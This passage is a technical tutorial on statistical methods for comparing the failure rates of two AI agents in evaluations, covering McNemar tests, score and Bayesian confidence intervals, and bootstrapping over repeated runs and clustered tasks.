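It never gives false alarms more often than the chosen significance level. But the possible P values are far apart when few tasks are discordant, so the actual rate is usually well below that level. The mid-p version reduces this caution by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each direction:

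mid-p = exact P − P(exactly b heads in b + c tosses)

(When b and c are equal, mid-p is 1 minus half that probability.)

A third version divides b − c by √(b + c) and looks the result up on the bell curve. The three versions give:

| Split | Exact | Mid-p | Large-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 11 to 6 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The running example is far from significant by any of these tests. The 4 to 0 split is borderline, and the exact test understates the evidence from it. A 5 to 0 split is significant at the 5% level with mid-p (P = 0.03), but only a 6 to 0 split is significant with the exact test.

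Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false alarm rates of these tests at 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% at every setting. The large-sample test averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% at 29% of the settings, with a maximum of 5.4%.

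The choice of test can change a conclusion. In one of their examples, doctors checked 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had the condition only afterwards and one only before. The exact test gives P = 0.070 and mid-p gives 0.039. In another, with 161 cancer patients and a split of 16 to 6, the values are 0.053 and 0.035.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test because it is conservative and has low power. That advice is too strong for some safety decisions, where an evaluator must keep the false alarm rate below a fixed limit. Mid-p's rate stayed below 5% at all the settings they tried, but no theorem guarantees it, so such an evaluator still has reason to use an exact test. The unconditional version, which considers every possible number of discordant pairs instead of only the observed one, offers the same guarantee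 with more power but is much harder to compute. Mid-p is the better default for most comparisons of agents.

### Intervals that allow for unseen failures

A P value does not show how large the difference might be, so an interval is still needed. Four methods avoid zero-width intervals by allowing for discordant tasks that the sample happened to miss.

#### Bonett–Price

The simplest is an adjustment by the statisticians Bonett and Price. It adds one imaginary task to each discordant cell and then applies the usual formula. In the version that Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, reproduce, the interval is

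(b − c)/(n + 2) ± 1.96 × √(b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(n + 2)) / (n + 2)

For the 4 to 0 case this is 3.9 ± 4.6 points, or −0.7 to 8.6. For the running example it is 1.0 ± 1.7, or −0.7 to 2.7. The two imaginary tasks matter a great deal next to four real ones and very little next to 17. (A similar adjustment by Agresti and Min adds half a task to each of the four cells.)

#### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian interval is computed by updating a prior distribution over the true rates with the data. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for the two success rates and a third prior for the correlation. Their program takes 10,000 draws from these priors, weights each by how probable it makes the observed results, and computes the interval from the weighted draws.

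This recipe needs more draws when failures are rare. Only about 25 of the 10,000 draws would have both failure rates below 5%, and even fewer would be close to the 3.0% and 2.0% of the running example. An interval based on so few draws would be unstable.

A simpler model avoids the problem by putting a uniform prior on the shares of the four cells. (Bowyer and colleagues use this prior for a different four-cell table, in their analysis of F1 scores.) The updated distribution then has a standard form, the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the four counts plus one. A program can sample from it directly:

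```
# both fail, only A fails, only B fails, neither fails
draws = dirichlet([4 + 1, 11 + 1, 6 + 1, 479 + 1], 100000)
difference = draws[:, 1] - draws[:, 2]
interval = percentile(difference, [2.5, 97.5])
```

The 95% credible interval is −0.7 to 2.7 points for the running example and −0.2 to 8.9 points for the 4 to 0 case. If the prior is acceptable, the true difference in each case has a 95% probability of lying within its interval.

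The prior is also the method's weak point. Adding one task to each cell amounts to expecting half of all tasks to be discordant, which is far too many for agents that fail a few percent of the time. If the prior adds only half a task to each cell, the interval for a 4 to 0 split no longer contains zero. The choice of prior hardly matters with 17 discordant tasks, but with four it can decide the main result, so an evaluator should fix the prior in advance and report it.

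#### Tango's score interval

Tango's interval, from 1998, tests every possible true difference and keeps those that fit the data, without adding imaginary tasks. It recalculates the standard error for each candidate difference, using the discordance expected if that candidate were true, whereas the simple formula uses a single standard error calculated from the observed discordance.

The case with no discordant tasks shows why this helps. If the true difference were 3 points, at least 3% of tasks would have to be discordant. In 100 tasks, the expected lead would be 3 failures with a standard error of 1.7. The observed lead of 0 would then be 1.8 standard errors away, within the cutoff of 1.96, so 3 points remains plausible. With a true difference of 4 points, it would be 2.04 standard errors away, beyond the cutoff. The boundary is at 3.7 points, and by symmetry the interval runs from −3.7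 to 3.7 points.

In general, the interval contains every difference θ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96, where

T = (b − c − nθ) / √(n(2q + θ(1 − θ)))

Here q is the most likely rate of tasks that only B fails, given the data and a true difference of θ:

q = (√(v² + 8nw) − v) / 4n, with v = (2n − b + c)θ − b − c and w = cθ(1 − θ)

A program finds the two ends by trying values of θ. For the running example they are −0.7 and 2.8 points.

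For the 4 to 0 case, the interval runs from 0.2 to 9.8 points, so it narrowly excludes zero. At θ = 0, T reduces to (b − c)/√(b + c), the statistic of the large-sample McNemar test, so the interval and that test always agree on whether to reject "no difference". Here the statistic is 4/√4 = 2.0, just above 1.96.

#### Newcombe's score interval

Newcombe applies the score idea to each agent separately. He first calculates a Wilson interval for each failure rate. For x failures in n tasks, with z = 1.96, this is

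(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

In the running example it runs from 1.8% to 4.9% for A and from 1.1% to 3.6% for B. The method then combines the distances from each rate to the ends of its interval. Write p for an observed rate, l and u for the ends of its Wilson interval, and φ for the correlation between the agents' failures:

lower end = (p_A − p_B) − √((p_A − l_A)² − 2φ(p_A − l_A)(u_B − p_B) + (u_B − p_B)²)

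upper end = (p_A − p_B) + √((u_A − p_A)² − 2φ(u_A − p_A)(p_B − l_B) + (p_B − l_B)²)

The lower end depends on how far A's rate might be below its estimate and B's above. A positive correlation makes the interval narrower, just as pairing reduces the variance. With e tasks that both agents fail and h that neither fails, the correlation is

φ = (eh − bc) / √((e + b)(c + h)(e + c)(b + h))

If eh is larger than bc, Newcombe's preferred version subtracts n/2 from the numerator of φ, but doesn't let it fall below zero. In the running example, this lowers φ from 0.31 to 0.27 and gives an interval of −0.7 to 2.9 points. If either agent has no failures, the method sets φ to zero. In the 4 to 0 case, the interval is −0.4 to 9.8 points.

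The correction matters most when the number of tasks that both agents fail is close to the number that neither fails, which is where the uncorrected version had its worst coverage. When the agents are reliable, the first number is much smaller than the second. In the running example, they are 4 and 479.

### Choosing an interval

The table collects the results, in percentage points. The columns for 100 tasks assume that no task fails with both agents.

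| Method | 0 to 0, 100 tasks | 4 to 0, 100 tasks | 11 to 6, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0.0 to 0.0 | 0.2 to 7.8 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0 to 0.0 | 1.0 to 8.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| Bonett–Price | −2.7 to 2.7 | −0.7 to 8.6 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Bayesian, uniform cells | −2.9 to 2.9 | −0.2 to 8.9 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Tango | −3.7 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 9.8 | −0.7 to 2.8 |
| Newcombe, corrected | −3.7 to 3.7 | −0.4 to 9.8 | −0.7 to 2.9 |

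With 17 discordant tasks, the six intervals differ by at most 0.3 points at either end, which is too little to change a decision. With four, only some of them exclude zero. That is expected when the evidence is borderline, as it is here with a mid-p value of 0.06, and it would be a mistake to treat an interval that excludes zero as evidence of a detected difference. The evaluation plan should specify the method, because an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the intervals can choose the conclusion too.

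The upper ends of the intervals matter as much as the lower ends. In the 4 to 0 case, the simple formula and the bootstrap stop at about 8 points, while both score intervals extend to 9.8, so the first two understate how much worse A could be.

In the most thorough comparison, *Recommended tests and confidence intervals for paired binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2014) assessed 24 methods. They recommend the mid-p and large-sample McNemar tests. For a confidence interval on the difference, they recommend Tango's method, as well as Newcombe's and Bonett–Price, which need only a closed formula.

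According to Erdoğan and Gülhan's summary, Tango's and Newcombe's intervals are conservative in small samples, meaning they contain the true value more than 95% of the time. Bonett–Price intervals are narrower than both, but their coverage can fall below 95% as the sample grows. The same review describes a simulation study by Wenzel and Zapf that partly disagreed, recommending the simple formula alongside Tango's interval. Averages over many settings can hide how a method behaves when failures are rare. The simple formula gives a zero-width interval when no tasks are discordant, which is reason enough not to use it in that setting.

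For agents that seldom fail, Tango's interval is a good default because it agrees with a standard test and handles one-sided tables without a prior. Newcombe's interval is a good substitute when a spreadsheet formula is more convenient. In Newcombe's own study, the exact tail-area interval had the best worst-case coverage. Its endpoints are the differences at which a lead as extreme as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. However, computing them requires nested searches, and few packages offer the method.

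The R package ratesci can now calculate several of these intervals with a single command. For the running example, the command is `rdpairci(x = c(4, 11, 6, 479))`. ratesci's *Paired contrasts* recommends a newer version of Tango's interval that corrects for skewness, so that the misses are split more evenly between the two ends. The supporting paper (Laud, 2026) is still under review.

### Do large-sample formulas suffice?

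Miller recommends the simple formula and sees little need for the bootstrap. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. But Bowyer and colleagues argue against the formula for test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they consider the bootstrap no safer.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for test sets with thousands of questions, and neither side expects the bootstrap to make up for a small sample. The two sides disagree about how many questions count as "large". Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no threshold, because it depends on the setting and is hard to know in advance. They argue that it is safer to routinely use a method that works for small samples and does no worse for large ones.

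When failures are rare, the accuracy of the normal approximation depends mainly on how many tasks the agents disagree on. The approximation is for the distribution of b − c, the number of tasks only A fails minus the number only B fails, and tasks on which the agents agree contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose that, out of 5,000 tasks, A alone fails 4 and B alone fails none. The test set is large by the usual standards, but the simple formula gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.158 percentage points, which excludes zero, while the exact P value is 0.125. Newcombe's experiment with up to 100,000 pairs shows the same thing across many settings.

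Conversely, a test set of a few hundred tasks can be large enough if the agents often disagree. Miller's formula is adequate for the running example because 17 tasks are discordant, with several on each side. It would not be adequate for two agents that each fail 0.5% of the same 500 tasks, because at most about five tasks would be discordant, and often fewer.

Evaluators can use a score interval for every comparison with one run per task, so they don't need to find the exact number of discordant tasks at which the formula becomes safe. Score intervals nearly match the formula's interval when there are many discordant tasks, remain usable when there are none, and take a fraction of a second to compute. If evaluators also publish the four counts of the paired table beside the interval, readers can check the result with a method of their choice.

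## What to resample when tasks are repeated or related

The methods so far assume that each agent attempts each task once and that the tasks are unrelated. Many agent evaluations meet neither condition. Evaluators rerun tasks because an agent's results can vary between runs (Zhao and Lin ran each of their cases three times), and they often write several variants of one scenario. Ten runs or variants of one task usually provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. In that case, a bootstrap that resamples them as if they were unrelated gives an interval that is too narrow.

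### Task noise and run noise

Suppose A fails task i with probability aᵢ and B fails it with probability bᵢ. By the law of total variance, the variance of a one-run paired difference has two parts:

Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) + E[aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)]

The first part is task noise. It is large if some tasks favour A and others favour B, so that the result depends on which tasks are in the test. The second part is run noise, which comes from agents that sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same task. If each agent runs each of n tasks K times, averaging the runs reduces only the second part:

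SE = √((task noise + run noise/K) / n)

One run per task is enough to estimate the sum of task noise and run noise, but not how much each contributes. Two different pairs of agents could have produced the running example's counts of 4, 11, 6 and 479. "Steady" agents always repeat their result on a task, so all of the variance (0.0339) is task noise. "Erratic" agents A and B each fail the same 16 tasks half the time, independently of each other. A alone fails another 14 half the time, B alone fails another 4 half the time, and neither ever fails the other 466. One run of each erratic agent gives the same four counts on average, but task noise is only 0.0089 and run noise is 0.0250.

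| Runs per task | SE, steady agents (points) | SE, erratic agents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Rerunning steady agents adds nothing, while rerunning erratic ones can halve the standard error. (How to divide a budget between tasks and runs therefore depends on the split, as well as on what each costs.)

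With at least two runs per task, an evaluator can estimate the split. If an agent fails f of its K runs on a task, its estimated run variance there is f(K − f)/(K(K − 1)). Adding the two agents' values and averaging over tasks gives the run noise. The task noise is the variance of the average differences across tasks, minus run noise/K. The subtraction matters because two averages over a few runs differ by chance even if the agents are equally good at the task. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question. Without a correction of this kind, the estimate of task noise was off by about 70%, and using more questions didn't help. (The subtraction can also give a negative number, which means that the task noise is too small to measure.)

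### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much success rates vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent resolves a reported issue in a software project. They tested every combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word), and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a configuration, the ten success rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

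Scores still varied between runs at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. One configuration scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to the way servers batch and parallelize requests, which can change a single word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched the whole directory and passed.

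These spreads come from repeating the same 500 tasks, so they contain no task noise. For the fine-tuned model DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4% of tasks with one harness, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The usual formula gives a one-run standard error of 2.1 points, so run noise made up about half of the variance. The absolute figures don't carry over to agents that rarely fail, because a 3% failure rate has less room to vary. Among the erratic agents above, A averages 15 failures per run, and its highest and lowest counts over ten runs would typically differ by about 8 failures, or 1.7 points, which is still more than the 1.0-point difference in the running example.

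*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in much more depth. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and six pairings of agent and model attempted this 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons using three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. All 312 runs used the same task, however, so they give no information about task noise.

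Pairing removes most of the task noise from a comparison between agents but can't remove run noise. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that run noise usually exceeds the task noise left after pairing. On MATH500, the standard error from task noise was typically less than half of that from run noise. In the comparison of two training runs described earlier, B led by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged each question's results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

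Wang's rule of thumb, that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score, has an explanation along these lines. Suppose both models have the same chance u of answering a question correctly, and u varies across questions following a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy. This distribution puts most questions near 0 or 1. There is then no paired task noise, and the run noise is

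E[2u(1 − u)] = p(1 − p)

which is exactly the variance of one model's pass/fail scores. For two agents that rarely fail, the same assumption implies that they share about half of their failures in any one run. The agents in the running example share fewer, 4 out of 15 and 10, which is why their difference is somewhat noisier than the rule predicts.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. Run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it. Wang observed this kind of shift on a set of programming questions, where task noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, while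 total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature can also affect the agent's performance. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### Resampling tasks, runs or both

With K runs per task, the paired bootstrap needs only a small change. Each task's score becomes the difference between two shares:

```
for each task i:
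    score[i] = (share of A's runs that fail) - (share of B's runs that fail)
```

The program then draws tasks as before, so all runs of a task enter or leave a replicate together. The interval estimates the difference in failure rates over the population of tasks, averaged over the agents' random behaviour. Although the program never resamples runs, the interval allows for noise from both tasks and runs, because run noise already makes the task scores vary. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses this design for its main result, drawing tasks 5,000 times and keeping every matched combination of model and repetition from each drawn task.

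Tango's score interval no longer applies, because task scores can now be fractions. But repeated runs ease the shortage of discordant tasks that made score intervals necessary. With ten runs each, the erratic agents would have different failure shares on about 31 tasks, compared with 17 discordant tasks in a single run. Steady agents would still differ on only 17. If only a few tasks have nonzero scores, the bootstrap is as unreliable as before, and a permutation test that swaps all of A's runs on a task with all of B's is a useful check.

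Two shortcuts give wrong answers. One is to pool all the runs and treat 500 tasks with ten runs each as 5,000 independent results. The other is to resample only the runs and keep the tasks fixed. The table shows the standard error that each approach would report on average for ten runs per task:

| Method | Steady agents (points) | Erratic agents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resample tasks with run averages | 0.82 | 0.48 |
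| Pool all runs as independent | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Run noise only | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Resample tasks, then runs | 0.82 | 0.52 |

For the steady agents, pooling turns the interval of −0.6 to 2.6 into one of 0.5 to 1.5. That is the interval that 5,000 different tasks would justify, although the 4,500 reruns revealed nothing new. Pooling divides both kinds of noise by the number of runs, when only run noise should shrink. Miller warns against it for this reason. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) shows the same problem with three levels of data. With m random seeds, K environments per seed and N attempts per environment, the variance of the average is

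seed variance/m + environment variance/(mK) + attempt variance/(mKN)

whereas a pooled bootstrap divides all three by mKN, which makes the seed term KN times too small.

An interval based on reruns alone describes the difference in benchmark accuracy, NIST's term for performance on the test's own items. For the steady agents, that difference is exactly 1.0 point. Such an interval is wrong for a claim about new tasks, and Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for using this kind of interval.

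The third option is to draw tasks and then, within each drawn task, draw runs:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 500 tasks at random, with replacement
    for each drawn task:
        draw K of A's runs and, separately, K of B's, with replacement
        score = (share of A's drawn runs that fail)
                - (share of B's drawn runs that fail)
    record the average score
```

This two-level bootstrap counts run noise twice. The observed averages already include noise from the K runs, and resampling the runs adds it again. On average, this inflates the run-noise variance by a factor of (2K − 1)/K, which is 1.5 with two runs per task, 1.8 with five, and close to 2 with many. In the worst case, when there is no task noise, the interval is up to 41% too wide. The error is small when task noise dominates or when K is large, as the last row of the table shows.

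An evaluator who has ten runs per task can use a variant of the two-level method to judge how far to trust a leaderboard that uses one. In this variant, the program draws only one run per agent from each drawn task, and the spread of the replicates shows how noisy a one-run evaluation would be.

### Related tasks

A cluster is a group of tasks whose outcomes tend to move together, such as variants of one scenario. The remedy is the same as for repeated runs, which are themselves a cluster of results on one task. The program draws whole clusters and keeps everything inside them:

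```
for each cluster c:
    total[c] = sum of the scores of its tasks
    size[c] = number of its tasks

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw as many clusters as there are, with replacement
    record (sum of drawn totals) / (sum of drawn sizes)
```

The interval now describes the difference over a population of scenarios, including ones the test doesn't contain. The standard error formula changes similarly. In Miller's paired version, the evaluator subtracts the average difference from each task's score difference, sums the results within each cluster, squares those sums, adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of tasks.

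Suppose the 500 tasks in the running example are 100 scenarios with five variants each. The 11 tasks that only A fails are in four scenarios (4, 3, 2 and 2), and the 6 that only B fails are in two others (4 and 2). Resampling scenarios instead of tasks raises the standard error from 0.82 to 1.45 points and widens the 95% interval from (−0.6, 2.6) to (−1.8, 3.8). When failures are rare, the standard error is approximately the square root of the sum of squared cluster totals, divided by n, which here is √(16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 16 + 4)/500 = √53/500.

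Miller measured the effect on three tests with Anthropic's models:

| Test | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions about 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 250 questions in ten languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

The ratio depends on cluster size and on how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. With B tasks per cluster and an intra-cluster correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + ρ(B − 1), known as the design effect. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between translations of the same question. These ratios are for single-model scores. Clustering may matter less for paired differences, because a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is equally hard for both models. But pairing doesn't help if one agent has a weakness that a whole scenario exposes, as in the example above.

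D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested several bootstraps in simulations based on DigiWorld, their benchmark of 387 scenarios in 15 mobile apps. Each scenario can appear in many configurations, with different data, visual themes and starting screens, and the agents run each sampled configuration 20 times. For one agent's overall score, resampling only the runs gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling scenarios raised it to 95%.

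D'Oro and colleagues conclude that all three levels are necessary. The simulations strongly support resampling scenarios, but none of the reported versions resamples scenarios alone. Since a scenario's average already contains the noise from its configurations and runs, that simpler version might have worked just as well.

They never resample the apps, because the apps are a curated set rather than a random sample. Most tasks in most benchmarks are also curated, so it is better to justify the choice by the intended claim. Keeping the apps fixed is right for a claim about new scenarios in these 15 apps. A claim about phone apps in general would require resampling whole apps, and 15 is a small number of clusters.

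### When clusters are few

The cluster bootstrap assumes that the observed clusters represent all the others, and ten or twenty may be too few for that. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with accuracy varying between the people who wrote the texts. With about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. Adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure raised coverage, but only to 91.7% with 20 people.

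The two-level bootstrap, with the same imaginary person, reached 94.7%, but probably only because two errors cancel. With 20 clusters, an interval needs to be about 10% wider than the bootstrap makes it, because the bootstrap slightly underestimates the variance and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Under Anglin's settings, double counting happens to widen the interval by about 10%. With only three texts per person, it widens the interval by over 20%, and Anglin found the two-level intervals too wide.

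Adjusting directly for the number of clusters is more predictable. The evaluator replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution, using one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. That value is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five. Anglin got 94.7% coverage with 20 people from a formula that made this adjustment and also divided the sample size by the design effect.

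This doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. In the clustered version of the running example, only six of the 100 scenarios have a nonzero total. A sign-flip test, which is the permutation test applied to whole scenarios, suits this case. For totals of 4, 3, 2, 2, −4 and −2, 40 of the 64 sign patterns give a sum at least as far from zero as the observed one, so P = 0.63, compared with 0.33 when the 17 tasks count separately.

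The choice of unit can change the conclusion. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran agents on a security benchmark with 400 cases from ten scenarios and changed only the order in which the tools were listed. For one agent, 33 cases changed in one direction and 7 in the other. An exact McNemar test on the cases gave P = 0.0002, while a sign-flip test on the ten scenarios gave P = 0.41, both adjusted for multiple comparisons. The change was real for these 400 cases, but it is weak evidence that a similar change would occur in other scenarios.

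Another approach is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each cluster its own effect and assumes that these effects come from a common distribution, so estimates for clusters with little data also draw on data from the rest. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items and a cluster bootstrap, on question-answering tests and one agent benchmark. The two methods that ignored clusters gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between models where there were none. The cluster bootstrap avoided this, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimate of how much reasoning helps was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

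That is a good reason to consider these models when clusters are few, but stable results aren't necessarily accurate. A model that pulls clusters towards a common average is steadier by design, and with few failures its results also depend on the prior.

### Comparing a system with itself

An evaluator can test much of this method by applying the whole analysis to two sets of runs from the same agent, labelled "A" and "B". The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero in at most about 5% of such comparisons. The two sets must not share any runs, since shared runs would make the agent look more consistent than it is.

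Two runs of the erratic agent A would have about 15 discordant tasks, almost as many as the 17 between A and B. So having 17 discordant tasks is not in itself a sign that two agents have different weaknesses.

Bounite and Iklassov found a hidden dependence between cases by comparing runs of the same agent. In each run, the benchmark software used one random seed to set the order of the tool list, so a single random choice affected all 400 cases. If cases varied independently and two runs of the same agent disagreed on a share D of n cases, the standard deviation of one run's overall rate should be √(D/(2n)).

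With a shared seed, the variance of the overall rate was 1.7 times this prediction, averaged over seven agents. In simulations with independent cases, a ratio that high came up only 1.6% of the time. When Bounite and Iklassov gave each case its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9 for the three agents they tested this way. A bootstrap over cases would miss the extra variance, because it too assumes that the cases in a run vary independently.

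Comparing the observed and predicted variances revealed a problem that counting false alarms did not. McNemar's test was significant in 3 of 52 self-comparisons, close to the expected 5%. But the 52 pairs came from only 30 runs, and even 52 independent pairs could easily produce 3 false alarms if the true rate were 10%.

A self-comparison only detects noise that differs between its two sets of runs. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated a run with the same seed on the same server, every outcome was identical, which would have suggested there was no noise. With a different seed, up to 17% of one agent's outcomes changed. A self-comparison can't detect task noise either, because both sets of runs come from the same agent, which has the same chance of failing a given task in each set.

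When a single random choice affects a whole run, adding tasks doesn't average out its effect. The evaluator can make the choice separately for each task, as Bounite and Iklassov did, or repeat the evaluation with several seeds and treat each seed as a cluster. Using the same order for both agents on each task also helps, because any effect the order has on both agents cancels in the paired difference.

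## What an interval that contains zero says about direction

The interval of −0.6 to +2.6 points in the running example leaves open which agent fails more often. Over 10,000 tasks, the data are compatible with anything from 60 fewer failures for A than for B to 260 more.

Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) uses an idea from the statisticians Jones and Tukey to explain why an interval that contains zero leaves the direction open. A two-sided test at the 5% level amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5% each. One tests the hypothesis that A fails no more often than B, and the other tests the hypothesis that A fails no less often than B. Rejecting either hypothesis would settle the direction, but neither is rejected when the interval contains zero.

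### Four misreadings

When an interval contains zero, zero is only one of many values that fit the data, so it is a mistake to conclude that "there is no difference". By the simple formula, a true difference of 1.0 point fits best because it equals the estimate, and 2.0 points fits exactly as well as zero because both are 1.0 point from the estimate. More generally, Greenland and colleagues point out that unless P equals 1, some other value is more compatible with the data than the null hypothesis. A P value can therefore be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, as Halsey (2025) also stresses in *Saying 'no' with confidence*.

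Medical researchers have long made this mistake. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample size calculation gave 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

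Even several null contrasts in a row don't establish that there is no difference. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five of which found a significant effect. Together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors were slow to appreciate the drugs' value because most of the individual trials had been inconclusive. In agent evaluations, four separate test sets that each split 11 to 6 would give four null contrasts, but the combined split of 44 to 24 has an exact P value of 0.02.

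A Bayes factor measures evidence for "no difference" by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If A and B are equally good, 17 discordant tasks split exactly 11 to 6 against A with probability 9.4%. Under the alternative hypothesis that every split is equally likely, the probability is 1/18, or 5.6%. The data therefore favour "no difference" by 1.7 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. Other null results can provide much stronger evidence. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results from one medical journal and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely.

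A failed more of these 500 tasks, so it would be wrong to report "no difference" in the test. It is still uncertain whether A fails more often in the population. "A is worse, but not significantly" is closer to the truth, but it blurs these two statements together and makes significance sound like a property of the agents rather than of one test result.

A third misreading, "the systems are equally safe", is the most dangerous if the failures are prohibited actions. Altman and Bland warn that P values can mislead when risks are small, because the intervals are likely to be wide. Here the interval is 3.2 points wide, and the failure rates themselves are only 3.0% and 2.0%. A release rule that accepts any new agent with a null contrast also rewards small tests. If A truly fails 1.0 point more often, a test like this one misses the difference about 77% of the time, and a smaller test misses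 it more often still. (Showing that two rates are close enough requires an equivalence margin and a different test.)

Altman and Bland accept that doctors should usually want positive evidence before adopting a new treatment. But they doubt that an absence of evidence justifies doing nothing when public health is at stake. By the same reasoning, a null contrast is a poor reason to dismiss a suspected safety problem.

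The last misreading is to treat the 95% as the probability that this result is noise, but the 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. A P value of 0.33 doesn't give that probability either. As Greenland and colleagues point out, it is calculated by assuming that only chance is at work, so it can't also be the probability of that assumption. Every estimate contains noise, so the question is whether there is also a real difference.

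Bjarnason and colleagues rightly caution that reported gains of 2 to 3 points "may reflect evaluation noise", but they are less careful with one of their own comparisons. A model solved 63.5% of tasks at one temperature and 63.8% at another, and they describe the 0.3-point difference as "well within the noise", citing the standard deviations of single runs, 1.1 and 1.6 points. But each figure is an average of ten runs, so the standard error of the difference is only about 0.6 points. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 1.6 on those tasks, and reporting that range is more informative than calling the difference noise.

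Reporting intervals instead of tests reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In the studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, people who saw intervals were less likely to say that an effect was present or absent, and more likely to discuss the range of possible sizes. Many still overstated how certain it was that the interval contained the true value.

### P value, share of replicates and posterior probability

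Readers who want a probability that A really is worse can find three different numbers in the same data:

| Number | Value | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact P value | 0.33 | How often 17 discordant tasks split at least as unevenly as 11 to 6 | The agents have equal failure rates |
| Share of replicates above zero | 86% | How often A fails more than B in a test set redrawn from the 500 tasks | The 500 tasks can stand in for the population |
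| Posterior probability | 88% | How probable it is that A fails more often in the population | Before the test, every split of the discordant tasks was equally plausible |

Only a posterior probability measures how likely A is to have the higher failure rate, and it depends on a prior. Among discordant tasks in the population, let s be the share that only A fails. A uniform prior treats every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With that prior, and a sample in which 11 tasks were failed only by A and 6 only by B, the posterior for s is a beta distribution with parameters 12 and 7. The posterior probability that s is above one half, and so that A fails more often than B, is 88%.

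The 86% comes from simulation alone. In the remaining replicates, B fails more often (about 9% of all replicates) or the agents tie (about 5%). If each tie counts as half, the share rises to 89%, almost the same as the posterior probability.

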